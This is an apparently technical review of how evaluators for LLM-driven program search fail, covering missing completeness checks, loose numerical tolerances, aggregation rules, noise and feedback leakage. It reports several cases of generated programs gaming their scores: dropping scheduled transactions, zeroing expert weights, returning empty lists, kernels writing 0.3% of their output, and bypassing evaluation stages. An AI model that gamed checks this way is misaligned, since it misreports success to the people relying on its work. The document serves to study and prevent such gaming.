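Cheng and colleagues favor diffs, at least at the start of a search. They report that full rewrites made reward hacking more frequent and harder to spot, though they give examples, such as Prism and Cloudcast, rather than rates. They also argue that small edits keep a new program close to a parent that already works. On a task of repairing faulty network measurements, OpenEvolve used diffs to produce a 174-line program that handled noisy data better than GEPA's 868-line program. The two frameworks differ in many other ways, so the diffs may not be the reason.

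The argument for free rewrites is that the best design may be structured differently from the starting program, and small edits may never reach it. Results from Gideoni and colleagues give this some support. Both of their simple methods write complete programs, while ShinkaEvolve relies largely on edits. The method that reuses earlier programs matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, and the one that writes each program independently did so on four. ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem, so these results can't establish that rewrites are better, but they do count against the idea that an efficient search needs edits.

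Much of the disagreement comes from the kinds of problem each side studied. In the mathematical problems, a program outputs a list of numbers, and the evaluator checks whether the list is, say, a valid packing of circles. With proper isolation, it doesn't matter how the program produced the list, so free rewriting carries little risk. In Prism, the memory limit was in the file the model could rewrite. Full rewrites would be much safer there too if the limit were in the evaluator and the evaluator checked the final placement against it.

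*RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) combines a narrow edit scope with a broad test. In each of 31 tasks taken from real software projects, a model writes one GPU function to a fixed specification. The evaluator puts the function into the original AI framework, then tests the function itself, the accuracy of a model that uses it and, where possible, the speed of the whole system. Huang and colleagues argue that a program can hardly speed up the whole system without a real gain. The drawback is that whole-system timing can miss small gains. If a function takes up 5% of the running time, doubling its speed makes the whole system only about 2.6% faster, which ordinary timing noise could hide.

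As a compromise, Cheng and colleagues suggest starting with diffs and switching to full rewrites when the search needs more varied programs. They advise removing any code that the search doesn't need to change from the file before the switch. The limits and bookkeeping that define a valid solution should be moved first, into files that only the evaluator can write to.

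## Metrics and correctness checks

An evaluator that keeps the rules of a task in its own files still has to test whether candidates follow them. A metric measures how well a candidate does the job, such as the cost of a data transfer or the running time of a program. A validity check is a pass-or-fail test of whether the candidate does the job at all. A simple way to combine them is

$$S(c) = V(c)\, M(c)$$

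where $M(c)$ is the metric, with higher values better, and $V(c)$ is 1 if candidate $c$ passes the check and 0 otherwise.

Costs, running times and error counts usually fall when a program does less work, so a search that minimizes one of them will favor candidates that do as little as the correctness check allows. For these metrics, the check has to test completeness, meaning that the output accounts for everything in the input.

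### A schedule with one transaction per workload

Oved and colleagues found that the evaluator for transaction scheduling lacked this test. In their setup, each candidate schedules three workloads of 100 transactions and receives the score

$$S = \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{1 + \text{makespan}}$$

The validity check confirmed only that no transaction appeared twice in a schedule. It didn't compare the schedule with the workload, so a schedule that left transactions out could still pass. The table shows the best program from each of three search strategies.

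| Strategy | Transactions scheduled | Makespan | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 300 of 300 | 227 | 4,386 |
| OpenEvolve | About 255 of 300 | About 200 | 4,973 |
| AdaEvolve | 3 of 300 | 46 | 21,277 |

AdaEvolve's program schedules one transaction per workload and drops the other 99. An empty schedule also contains no repeats, so it would presumably pass and score 1,000,000, if the simulator can run it. OpenEvolve's program is harder to spot because its score is only 13% above that of the complete schedule, which looks like an ordinary improvement. It completes two workloads and drops about 45 transactions from the third.

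The missing check is short. Number the transactions in a workload from 0 to $n-1$, and let the candidate return the schedule $(s_1, \dots, s_m)$. The schedule is complete and free of repeats if and only if

$$m = n \quad\text{and}\quad \{s_1, \dots, s_m\} = \{0, 1, \dots, n-1\}$$

In Python this check is one line, `sorted(schedule) == list(range(n))`. The value of $n$ must come from the evaluator's own copy of the workload, because a count taken from the candidate's output would match any schedule. The evaluator should also calculate the makespan itself. In the code Cheng and colleagues print for this task, the scheduler returns a total cost along with the schedule.

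Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs dropped 99 transactions per workload, which distorts its average as well as its best result. Its mean score per run was 4,766, ahead of 4,255 for EvoX and 4,229 for OpenEvolve. If those two runs each scored about 21,277, the other 38 averaged about 3,900, which would put AdaEvolve last.

None of this shows that the 60% offline gain reported in 2025 relied on the same gap. Cheng and colleagues used five traces of 500 transactions each, and their printed code for the winning scheduler builds its orders from the full list of transactions. Their paper also gives average scores for each framework, apparently on the same scale as the table above. They range from about 3,600 to 4,240, all below the score of the best complete schedule. A program that dropped a few transactions could score in that range, but one that dropped nearly all of them could not.

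### Missing work in other tasks

The load-balancing task EPLB had a similar gap. Its balance metric divides the average load per GPU by the highest load on any GPU, so 1.0 is perfect. Cheng and colleagues report that the LLM achieved high balance by assigning zero weight to 97% of the experts.

Suppose two GPUs serve four experts with loads of 60, 20, 10 and 10. Without extra copies, the best placement puts 60 on one GPU and 40 on the other, for a balance of 50/60, or 0.83. A program that gives the two busiest experts zero weight has only the two loads of 10 left to place, so it scores 1.0 even though 80% of the work is not assigned to any GPU. The researchers fixed the evaluator by requiring at least one copy of every expert. In another of their tasks, designing teams of AI agents, some candidates bypassed one stage of the evaluation and scored well without doing the whole task.

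### Program repair and its weak tests

Researchers in automated program repair met this problem long before LLMs could write code. GenProg, an early system, evolves changes to a faulty program and scores each version by the number of tests it passes. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes, describes GenProg's attempt to repair a sorting program. The tests checked whether the output was in order but not whether it contained the same numbers as the input, so GenProg made the program return an empty list.

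GenProg's developers reported in 2012 that it had fixed 55 of 105 defects in real software. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the 414 patches behind that figure. Only 110 produced correct outputs on the inputs in GenProg's own test suite, and GenProg had correctly repaired just 2 of the 105 defects.

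Most of the bad patches passed because the tests didn't check that the program's output was correct. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, which usually signals no error. For the PHP language, the test script was itself a PHP program that GenProg ran on the patched version of PHP, so a patch that made the script crash could count as a pass. Qi and colleagues also found that 104 of the 110 patches with correct test outputs amounted to deleting code or inserting an early exit. Typically, the only test that used a feature was the one that triggered its fault, so a patch could pass by removing the feature. One such patch deleted a faulty overflow check and reopened a security hole that let a remote attacker run code.

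The researchers built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality, to see how much the more elaborate search had contributed. Kali produced patches that passed the tests for 27 defects, compared with 18 for GenProg, and 3 of Kali's repairs were correct. When the researchers reran GenProg with better tests, it found 13 new patches, all incorrect. After they added two more tests, it found none. Better tests prevent a false report of success, even though they can't help a search find a correct program that is out of its reach.

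Program repair researchers now often count plausible patches separately from correct ones. In *Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models in Automated Program Repair* (2025), a patch is "plausible" if it passes every test and "correct" if two authors manually judge it equivalent to the developer's fix. The paper defines precision as the number of correctly repaired bugs divided by the number with a plausible patch. By that measure, GenProg's precision was 2 out of 18, or 11%.

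Weak tests tend to miss more faults in larger programs. In SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues found that the gap between visible and held-out pass rates tends to widen with program size. The 90th percentile of the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation in the gap, so some small programs had large gaps too.

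### Checking numerical output

Checks on GPU programs must allow small differences in output, because two correct programs can round their results differently. KernelBench accepts a kernel if its outputs on random inputs are close to those of a trusted PyTorch version. It overstated the share of correct kernels by 31 percentage points, which Zhu and colleagues traced to these inputs. The input values changed each time, but the shape and memory layout did not, so a kernel that works only for that shape would pass.

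The definition of "close" can also be at fault. KernelBench accepts an output value $\hat{y}$ in place of the correct value $y$ if

$$|\hat{y} - y| \le a + r|y|$$

with $a = r = 0.01$ for 16-bit numbers. If every correct value is smaller than 0.01, an output made entirely of zeros passes. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, found that this was so for 4 of the 60 problems they checked. One of the four is softmax, an operation that turns each row of numbers into positive values that sum to 1. The rows in this problem have 393,216 entries, so a typical correct value is about 0.0000025, some 4,000 times smaller than the tolerance.

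Two kernels in their own experiments passed this way. One applied softmax to blocks of 1,024 numbers rather than to whole rows, so its rows summed to 384 instead of 1. For two days, the researchers treated it as their best result. The other seemed to run 283 times as fast as PyTorch but had written only 0.3% of its output. They investigated it because a speed-up of that size is physically impossible for this operation.

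Agarwal and colleagues propose measuring the error relative to the size of the correct output,

$$\frac{\lVert \hat{y} - y \rVert}{\lVert y \rVert} < 0.02$$

An all-zero output makes the left side exactly 1, so that output fails however small the correct values are. They also check how much of the output the kernel wrote and whether known properties hold, such as softmax rows summing to 1. Any one of these tests would have caught both kernels.

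Other evaluators use a wider range of inputs. *AutoKernel* (2026) times a kernel only after it passes five stages of tests, which include 8 to 10 input configurations in three number formats, extreme values, three runs that must give identical results, and awkward sizes such as 1,023 and 4,097. Its tolerances for 16-bit numbers are still absolute (0.01 or 0.02, depending on the format), so it can catch an all-zero output only when some correct value is larger than the tolerance. In *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026), tests with varied shapes caught all 9 faulty kernels in a collection of 24 and passed all 15 correct ones. This result is encouraging, but the collection is small and the researchers built it themselves.

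*CompoundingKernel* (2026) counts a kernel as a failure if it completes only some of the workloads, and it repeats its robustness tests with 16 random seeds on the exact file to be submitted. Its developers considered formal verification, which would prove a kernel correct for all inputs, but the best tool they found covered only about 16% of their problems.

The failure rate in the largest audit of this kind depends heavily on whether kernels must handle infinities and NaN ("not a number", the marker for an undefined result) as PyTorch does. Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, tested 2,638 kernels that another system had accepted as correct. They found that 1,043 of them (39.5%) failed tests that involve no numerical tolerance, such as giving identical output on repeated runs. But 868 of those kernels failed the test for special values,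 returning an ordinary number where PyTorch would return an infinity or NaN. Without that test, 229 kernels (8.7%) fail.

Shah and Shrestha argue that the test is fair because each kernel is meant to be a drop-in replacement for a particular PyTorch module. That seems right for a kernel in a general library, since a NaN is often the first sign of a fault during training, and a kernel that hides it lets training continue on bad data. For a service that never receives infinities or NaNs, 8.7% is the more relevant figure. Even without the infinity and NaN test, 42.9% of the kernels break at least one rule once tests with a tolerance are included.

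Checks can also reject good candidates. Agarwal and colleagues at first measured errors of 140% in three correct convolution kernels. Their test gave the kernels different random weights from the trusted version, so the outputs could not have matched.

### How the aggregation rule changes the winner

After candidates pass the validity check, the evaluator usually has to combine several measurements into one score. Suppose a program runs a small job that takes 1 second and a large job that takes 100 seconds, and three candidates speed them up by different amounts.

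| Candidate | Small job | Large job | Geometric mean | Speed-up in total time | Lowest speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4× | 1× | 2.00 | 1.01 | 1.0 |
| B | 1× | 1.5× | 1.22 | 1.49 | 1.0 |
| C | 1.2× | 1.2× | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.2 |

A wins by geometric mean, B wins by total time, and C is the only candidate that meets the 1.1 threshold on every job. All the measurements are accurate, so the winner depends entirely on which rule is used to compare them.

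The geometric mean multiplies the two speed-ups and takes the square root. Doubling the speed of either job raises it by the same factor, whether the job takes 1 second or 100, which is why a large gain on a small job counts for so much. This makes sense if nobody knows which jobs will be common, and the ranking has the advantage of not depending on which program serves as the baseline. If the aim is to save time on a known mix of jobs, each job should count in proportion to the time it takes. Agarwal and colleagues use the standard formula

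$$\text{share of time saved} = \sum_i s_i \left(1 - \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

where $s_i$ is the share of running time that operation $i$ takes and $\sigma_i$ is its speed-up. Their median verified speed-up was 1.235. On an operation that takes 3% of the time this saves 0.6% overall, and on one that takes 40% it saves 7.6%. In the LLMs they profiled, only 9% to 17% of the running time went to operations that such kernels could plausibly improve, and they estimate a total saving of 1.3% to 2.5%. For a recommender system the corresponding figures were 58% and 8.6%.

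The choice of threshold can also reverse a ranking. KernelBench's measure, fast$_p$, is the share of tasks for which a model produces a correct kernel at least $p$ times as fast as PyTorch. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) compared several models on 100 tasks. QwQ-32B beat o4-mini by 23% to 21% at a threshold of 1, but o4-mini led by 13% to 10% at 1.5. Those margins are only two or three tasks and could be due to chance. The ranking reverses more clearly between the paper's other measures. QwQ-32B solved more tasks correctly (56% against 38%), while o4-mini had the higher average speed-up (0.78 against 0.53, counting a failed task as zero).

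A weighted sum has the further problem that its parts may be in different units. One of the ADRS tasks, LLM-SQL, reorders a table so that an LLM can reuse more of its earlier work from row to row. The score is

$$0.95 \times \text{hit rate} + 0.05 \times \frac{1}{1 + \text{runtime}}$$

Cheng and colleagues describe this as an equally weighted average, but the formula gives the hit rate 19 times the weight of the runtime term. If runtime is in seconds, cutting it from 2 to 1 raises the score as much as 0.9 percentage points of hit rate, and cutting it from 20 to 10 as much as only 0.2 points. If it were measured in milliseconds, both cuts would add almost nothing to the score. They also say they struggled to decide how to weigh balance against speed in EPLB, and settled on equal weights. It helps to work out a few such trade-offs before the search and ask someone who runs the real system whether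 they would accept them.

A requirement that belongs in the validity check can also be added to the score. The score for Prism, which places LLMs on GPUs, is the success rate plus the reciprocal of the highest GPU pressure. Scores run from about 22 for the human design to 26 for the evolved ones, and the success rate can presumably add no more than 1. Under this formula alone, a program that failed half its cases would lose 0.5 points and could more than make up for it by lowering the pressure. Oved and colleagues, however, used separate validity checks to exclude invalid candidates on this task.

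### Smooth scores and strict requirements

A strict check gives a search little guidance before its first success. In most of GenProg's tasks, the faulty program already passed every test but one, so it scored only one point below a full repair. Qi and colleagues point out that the search therefore had no intermediate scores to guide it and could easily become random guessing. For this reason, Cheng and colleagues recommend scores that vary smoothly and are reduced, rather than set to zero, for invalid programs. This approach worked well for the touching cylinders problem, which used a distance-based score.

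*Kevin* shows how partial credit can go wrong. Baronio and colleagues trained a model by reinforcement learning to write GPU kernels. When they rewarded kernels for merely compiling or running, the model learned to write kernels that compiled but weren't necessarily correct. They settled on a score of zero for an incorrect kernel and 0.3 plus the speed-up for a correct one. Many kernels that were one small fix away from working then scored zero, and progress stalled after about 50 training steps.

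Their solution was to leave the check as it was and change how the credit is shared. The model gets several attempts at each task and sees the results of the earlier ones. The reward for attempt $t$ is

$$R_t = \sum_{i \ge t} 0.4^{\,i-t}\, S_i$$

where $S_i$ is the strict score of attempt $i$. Suppose the first kernel is incorrect, the second is correct and runs at 0.8 times PyTorch's speed, and the third runs at twice PyTorch's speed. Their scores are 0, 1.1 and 2.3. The first attempt then earns 0 + 0.4 × 1.1 + 0.16 × 2.3, or about 0.81, because it led to working kernels. An incorrect kernel that leads nowhere still earns nothing. Compared with a model trained on single attempts, the new model solved the same share of test tasks (82%), but its average speed-up rose from 0.85 to 1.10.

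Transaction scheduling could have a smooth score too. Suppose the evaluator multiplies the original score by $q$, the share of transactions scheduled. AdaEvolve's program falls from 21,277 to 213 and OpenEvolve's from 4,973 to about 4,230, so the complete schedule wins with 4,386. A search could use this score to improve a program that still misses a few transactions. But an incomplete schedule with makespan $m'$ would still beat a complete one with makespan $m$ whenever

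$$\frac{1 + m'}{1 + m} < q$$

Under the smooth score, OpenEvolve's program loses because it dropped 15% of the transactions but cut the makespan by only about 12%. A program that dropped the 15% with the most conflicts and cut the makespan by 20% would win. The smooth score can therefore guide the search, but any program the researchers report must also pass the strict check that all 300 transactions are present.

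## Noise and the choice of the best score

A schedule can contain all 300 transactions and still get a different score each time the evaluator runs it. Timings vary with the processor's temperature and the machine's other work, and some simulators draw random inputs. This noise is one of the errors that make a search's winner look better than it is, even if no candidate exploits the evaluator. Smith and Winkler (2006) studied the same effect in business decisions and named it in their paper's title, *The Optimizer's Curse*.

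### How much the top score overstates the winner

Suppose 100 programs all take exactly 100 ms, and each timing has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation $s$ of 2 ms. A single timing of a single program is correct on average. But the search reports the fastest of 100 timings, which averages about 95 ms, so it shows a 5% gain where there is none. For $n$ equally good candidates, the top score is too high by $\kappa_n s$ on average, where

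$$\kappa_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\, n\, \varphi(z)\, \Phi(z)^{n-1}\, dz$$

and $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. The value of $\kappa_n$ is 0.85 for 3 candidates, 1.54 for 10, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

The direction of the error doesn't depend on normal noise or equal candidates, as a short proof in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) shows. Let $w$ be the candidate with the highest score and $b$ the one that is truly best. Then $S_w \ge S_b$ and $T_w \le T_b$, so

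$$S_w - T_w \;\ge\; S_b - T_b$$

If the scores are unbiased, the top-scoring candidate's score is on average at least as high as its true value.

The top score overstates the chosen candidate's value less when the candidates clearly differ. With three candidates whose true values are one standard deviation of noise apart, the top score is 0.54 standard deviations too high, and the best candidate wins 73% of the time. When they are three standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. These numbers come from a correction by Smith and Winkler (2007), whose original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54.

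### Estimating the winner's true value

If the candidates' true values follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$, the expected true value of a candidate with score $S$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[T \mid S] = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}\,(S - \mu)$$

The formula moves, or shrinks, each score toward the average, more strongly when the noise is larger. Suppose scheduling policies save 20% on average, with $\tau = 1$ and $s = 2$ percentage points. A policy that scores 26% in one run has an expected saving of 21.2%. Another policy averages 24% over 16 runs, so its noise is 0.5 points and its expected saving is 23.2%. The second policy is the better choice despite its lower score. If every candidate has the same noise, shrinkage leaves the ranking unchanged and corrects only the reported gain.

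Smith and Winkler recommend this kind of adjustment, which removes the average overstatement if the assumed distribution is right. A search can estimate the distribution from its own records, since repeated runs of one candidate give $s^2$ and the variance of scores across candidates gives $\tau^2 + s^2$. However, the normal distribution assigns very low probability to rare breakthroughs, so the formula may shrink the score of a real one too much.

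*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) tested shrinkage on searches in which a language model rewrites its own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the search kept the best if it scored higher than the current one on a small set of test items. With 16 items, the winners' measured advantage over the average of their round was 5.0 points too high. Shrinkage brought it to within 0.6 points of the true advantage on average, although estimates from single searches were imprecise.

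In a larger study by Hu and Tang, the final score exceeded accuracy on unseen items by 13 to 20 points when the search used 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it used 256. The searches reused the same items in every round, so some of the gap may come from overfitting to them.

### How noise affects later rounds

A search can accept worse candidates even if it considers only one at a time. Suppose a new candidate is worse than the current best by $s$, and the noise in the measured difference also has standard deviation $s$. The candidate wins 16% of the time, and when it wins, it appears better by about $0.53s$ on average. A search may test many worse candidates. In Hu and Tang's experiments, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites after the first round were real improvements.

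Noise can also keep better programs from replacing one that got a lucky score. *Verifier Noise Is a Temperature* (2026) points out that databases like FunSearch's keep the score that got a program accepted, which tends to be too high. If the current best was the luckiest of 100 equally good programs, its stored score is about $2.5s$ too high. A new program that is truly better by $s$ then needs an error of at least $1.5s$ in its favor to replace it, so the search rejects it 93% of the time. Scoring the current best again alongside each new program removes this problem but requires an extra evaluation each time.

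*Feedback Over Form* (2026) evolved pipelines of small language models that write code. It tested each pipeline once on 25 problems, so one lucky answer could raise a score by 4 percentage points. Scores fell by 5% to 7% when averaged over five runs, and the pipeline with the best average did not come from the search with the highest original score.

### Forty runs of each search method

Oved and colleagues measured a different kind of randomness, which comes from the search itself. They ran three search methods on five tasks, with 40 independent runs (which they call seeds) of 200 iterations for each method and task. From these records, Oved and colleagues calculated the score to expect from any smaller number of runs. If $x_{(1)} \le \dots \le x_{(40)}$ are the best scores from each run, the expected best of $k$ runs is

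$$\sum_{j=k}^{40} \frac{\binom{j-1}{k-1}}{\binom{40}{k}}\, x_{(j)}$$

This is the average of all 40 scores when $k = 1$ and the highest score when $k = 40$. The table shows the results for two tasks. Higher scores are better, and Cloudcast scores are in thousandths.

| Method | Cloudcast, 1 run | Cloudcast, 40 runs | Prism, 1 run | Prism, 40 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 1.19 | 1.82 | 26.254 | 26.256 |
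| OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 | 26.240 | 26.256 |
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1.59 | 26.285 | 26.788 |

EvoX ranks last on Cloudcast with one run and first with 40. The LLM writes different programs in each run, and EvoX's runs were usually worse than the other methods' but occasionally much better. The Cloudcast evaluator always gives the same program the same score, so measurement noise can't explain the change in rank. EvoX's rise from 1.19 to 1.82 is therefore a real gain on the test configurations, unlike the 5% gain among the 100 identical programs.

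The leader also changed on a geometry problem, from AdaEvolve with one run to EvoX with 40 runs. On transaction scheduling, the missing completeness check makes the comparison unreliable. The results are good evidence that rankings depend on the number of runs. They are weaker evidence that EvoX is the best method for Cloudcast with 40 runs, because its lead there comes from one program from one run.

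The best way to divide a budget also varied. With about 800 proposals on Prism, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 iterations and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22. The division made little difference in this example, however, because both methods' scores on Prism barely changed with more runs.

A claim about one candidate needs evidence about that candidate only. For example, a fair test of two programs is enough to show that a particular Cloudcast program sends data more cheaply than the human design, however many runs it took to find the program. A claim that EvoX is a better search method than OpenEvolve needs repeated searches with both, and it should state how many runs and iterations each method had. Retesting the winning programs can't replace those searches. In *KernelShift* (2026), where agents speed up processor code, retiming the same code changed the result by 0.2%, but the speed-ups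 from three separate agent runs varied by 4.5%.

Three runs per method are often too few. On Cloudcast with GPT-5, Cheng and colleagues report an average cost of 926.9 for OpenEvolve and 954.8 for ShinkaEvolve, with standard deviations of 171 and 125. With three runs each, the standard error of the difference is about 122, so the gap of 28 is no evidence that either framework is better.

### A network task with random start times

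Measurement noise and search randomness combine in another of Cheng and colleagues' tasks. Candidates control how fast computers in a data center send data, to keep throughput high and queues short. The simulator starts the data flows at random times within a 10 ms window, so identical code can get different scores.

GEPA rejected 89% to 97% of proposed programs on this task because each had to improve on its parent in a small first test. With GPT-5, GEPA's final score averaged 68.97 over three runs, the same as the human design, while OpenEvolve averaged 92.24. Cheng and colleagues blame the noisy first test for rejecting valid programs. Noise is probably part of the reason, but if a new program and its parent both get fresh scores with similar noise, a truly better program should lose less than half the time. Many of the rejected programs were therefore probably no better than their parents.

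Cheng and colleagues report a 14.71-point "variance" between identical runs of ShinkaEvolve, apparently meaning a difference in score. They attribute it to ShinkaEvolve's periodic summaries of successful programs, which can turn one program's lucky success into advice that redirects the whole search. They recommend waiting longer before using such summaries.

They also judge OpenEvolve the most resilient to noise, because its large population averages out errors. Their figures support this only in part, since OpenEvolve's scores varied less than ShinkaEvolve's with GPT-5 (standard deviations of 4.8 versus 18.7) but more with Gemini 3 (13.2 versus 7.7).

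### What the remedies cost

Averaging $m$ independent runs divides the noise by $\sqrt{m}$. Four runs per candidate halve the overstatement, but on a fixed budget the search can then test only a quarter as many candidates. Hu and Tang found that using 256 items instead of 16 increased the real gain by 10.5 and 6.4 points for two models that classified questions. The larger set made no detectable difference on school mathematics, and it didn't detectably help GEPA, which could search ten times as much with the small set.

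Cheng and colleagues suggest taking the median of several evaluations, which limits the effect of an occasional very slow run. In *KernelBrain* (2026), the slowest 1% of timings for one GPU program were at least 25% above the median. If the noise is normally distributed, a median needs about 57% more runs than an average for the same precision. The median also hides slow runs that may matter to users.

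Isolated hardware removes interference from other programs, and Cheng and colleagues used it for the timings in EPLB. The isolation can be brief, because according to *KREX* (2026) only the timing itself needs exclusive use of a GPU, and the timing took 0.22 seconds of a typical 2.6-second test.

*Hardware-Attributed Operator Profiling for PyTorch* (2026) explains that clock speeds can still change on an isolated GPU, typically by 5% to 15% between measurements. A more efficient program may use less power and so run at a higher clock speed, which exaggerates its gain. Fixing the clock at a speed the GPU can sustain prevents this. *What Irregularity Costs* (2026) reports that a clock rose from 1,575 to 2,842 MHz within one session. Its test software alternates between the programs and changes which one goes first, so the rise can't skew the comparison toward one of them.

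Fresh evaluation of the finalists is usually the least compute-intensive way to correct a reported gain. Hu and Tang's study scored the first and last versions from its instruction-writing searches on 64 unused items, using a tenth of the compute of the search's own evaluations. This removed the average bias and cut the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points, which was still as large as a typical gain. Choosing between finalists by their fresh scores brings back some overstatement. With five equally good finalists and ten runs each, the overstatement is about $0.37s$, so the chosen finalist needs another set of runs before its score is published.

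If a new candidate must beat the current best, often called the incumbent, by a margin, a lucky candidate is less likely to replace it. *EvoCast* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) replaces a forecasting model only if the new one passes a comparison over several random seeds. If the new model improves in a single run but fails that comparison, the system records the result as "unstable" and keeps the old model.

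Requiring a margin also rejects small real gains. In Hu and Tang's question-classification searches, a strict statistical test lost 7.4 and 12.3 points of real gain for the two models. None of the acceptance rules they tried reliably beat keeping whichever candidate scored higher. Their candidates were instructions rather than programs, but the result is a reason to be lenient during the search and strict about the final claim.

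### Choosing the number of repeats

The number of repeats depends on the noise and on $\delta$, the smallest gain that would matter in practice. Suppose the evaluator runs the incumbent and a new candidate $m$ times each, and their noise has standard deviations $s_0$ and $s_1$. The standard formula is

$$m = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,(s_0^2 + s_1^2)}{\delta^2}$$

Here $z_\alpha$ sets the risk of accepting a candidate with no gain, and $z_\beta$ the risk of missing one with a gain of $\delta$. For risks of 5% and 20%, the values are 1.645 and 0.842. If both programs have the same noise $s$, then $m \approx 12.4\,(s/\delta)^2$, and the candidate passes if its average beats the incumbent's by about two-thirds of $\delta$.

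With 2% noise, a 4% gain takes 4 runs of each program to detect, a 2% gain takes 13, a 1% gain takes 50, and a 0.5% gain takes 198. If a gain needs too many runs, developers can either reduce the noise or accept that the evaluator can't detect it.

These figures are for a single test. Among 100 candidates with no gain, about five would pass. Keeping the risk of any false pass among them to 5% raises the multiplier from 12.4 to about 34. If only five finalists get fresh tests, the multiplier is about 20.

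The noise estimate should come from new candidates as well as the starting program. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), unchanged programs measured within 2% of their true relative speed, but one optimized program's running time had a standard deviation of 14.5% of its average. Noise also differs between tasks. In *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop* (2026), repeated runs of the same program typically differed by 0.5% on one task and 8.5% on another. If the standard deviations differ by the same ratio, detecting an equal gain on the second task takes about 290 times as many runs.

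A noise estimate from few runs is uncertain. In the case study, a test with 5 to 11 pairs of runs had a nominal 5% risk of passing a candidate with no gain, but the actual risk was 7% to 9%. The developers also required a gain of at least 0.5% to guard against this.

The formula assumes that errors are independent from run to run. Fifty timings in a row on a hot GPU may all share the same error, so the repeats should cover several sessions, and several machines if the claim covers more than one. Testing two programs in pairs reduces the number of runs needed only if the same noise affects both. Across 1,354 pairs in the case study, the correlation between the two programs' errors was −0.001, so pairing canceled none of the noise.

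## How much feedback the generator should receive

Repeated runs make a score more precise, but they can't show whether candidates have become tuned to the cases used to compute it. Such tuning depends partly on feedback, which is all the information about a candidate that the evaluator returns to the generator, from one bit to full logs.

"Strong feedback" can refer to guidance, which is how much the feedback helps the generator improve the target quantity, or to leakage, which is how many bits of information it reveals about the evaluation data. The two often rise together, because the easiest way to explain a failure is to show the case that caused it. A generator that sees the exact trace on which its policy missed a deadline can work out what went wrong, but it can also write a special rule for that trace. Feedback can also provide much more of one than the other. Printing a score to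 fifteen decimal places instead of two adds leakage and almost no guidance. A message that threads are waiting for the same lock gives useful guidance and reveals little about the evaluation data.

### What detailed feedback adds

A strong case for rich feedback comes from key-value stores, simple databases that store and retrieve values by key. *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel et al., 2026) describes Jitskit, in which LLM agents write a whole store for one workload and one machine. In early runs, agents that saw only one end-to-end number, such as throughput, made obvious improvements for 8 to 12 iterations and then explored more or less at random. Low throughput can come from a slow disk, threads competing for a lock or a cache that discards the wrong data, and each problem needs a different fix. Jitskit therefore also measures cache hits, lock contention and disk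 activity, and a separate agent turns these measurements into advice for the next design.

On a workload of half reads and half writes with 8 GB of memory, Jitskit's store handled 2.14 million operations per second with the extra measurements and 0.57 million without them. FASTER, an established store written by people, handled 0.93 million. With 16 GB, Jitskit's store handled 1.36 million with the measurements and 0.96 million without them, and FASTER handled 1.23 million. Liu and colleagues give one figure per setting, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The test also used the workload the agents were optimizing for, which is appropriate for a specialized store but can't reveal overfitting.

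*MoMHa* (2026) searches for better software to run around LLMs. On a text-classification task, it reached 57.0% accuracy when the generator saw full records of each run, 41.0% with scores alone, and 34.9% with scores plus a written summary. According to the paper, this is probably because a summary hides which of several model calls failed. The same caution applies here, since these are the best accuracies found during the search and overfitting may account for some of the gain. *Verifier-guided discovery of exact high-order mimetic operators with large language models* (2026) avoids this problem by using a separate verifier to judge the programs, which compute numerical versions of derivatives. The verifier accepted 55.0% of programs when the model had seen full metrics for earlier ones, compared with 26.7% and 16.7% in two conditions with less information.

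*Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026), a study of code optimization for particular hardware, found that feedback helps where the model already knows the domain well and can destabilize the search where it doesn't.

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Lineage Is Memory*, separated the effect of feedback from the effect of building on earlier candidates. They ran 1,750 short searches for better prompts and small programs, and scored the results on held-out data. When each round built on the best candidate so far, accuracy in round 2 was 0.173 higher with a summary of all that candidate's failures than with a list of only four. By round 4, the gap had closed. As the candidate improved, other failures replaced the solved cases on the list, so even at four failures per round, the list included 46% to 86% of the search set over a whole search.

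Even correct answers can be legitimate feedback. In one task that Yang and Shi used, a model sorted bank customers' questions into 12 categories whose names appeared only in the feedback. Adding a sentence that told the model to copy such facts into its prompt raised held-out accuracy from 0.372 to 0.856. Learning the names was not overfitting, because they were part of the task and applied to the held-out questions too.

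### Three levels of feedback on "Can't Be Late"

Cheng and colleagues compared three levels of feedback on the "Can't Be Late" task. Minimal feedback gave only the total cost, and the resulting policies cut costs by 7.7%. Moderate feedback showed the five worst scenarios and led to a 13.0% cut. Detailed feedback broke down several measures for every trace and led to a 10.2% cut. The researchers conclude that some detail helps but too much can lead to overfitting.

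That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it, because the paper doesn't separate the scores on the feedback traces from those on unseen traces at each level. A long breakdown might also distract the model from the few traces that matter. Chance could also explain the result, since the paper gives no spread for these three figures. In its main experiments on the same task, the standard deviation over three runs ranged from 0.5 to 5.0, on a scale where the best human policy scores about 102. The gap between moderate and detailed feedback is 2.8 percentage points, well within that range.

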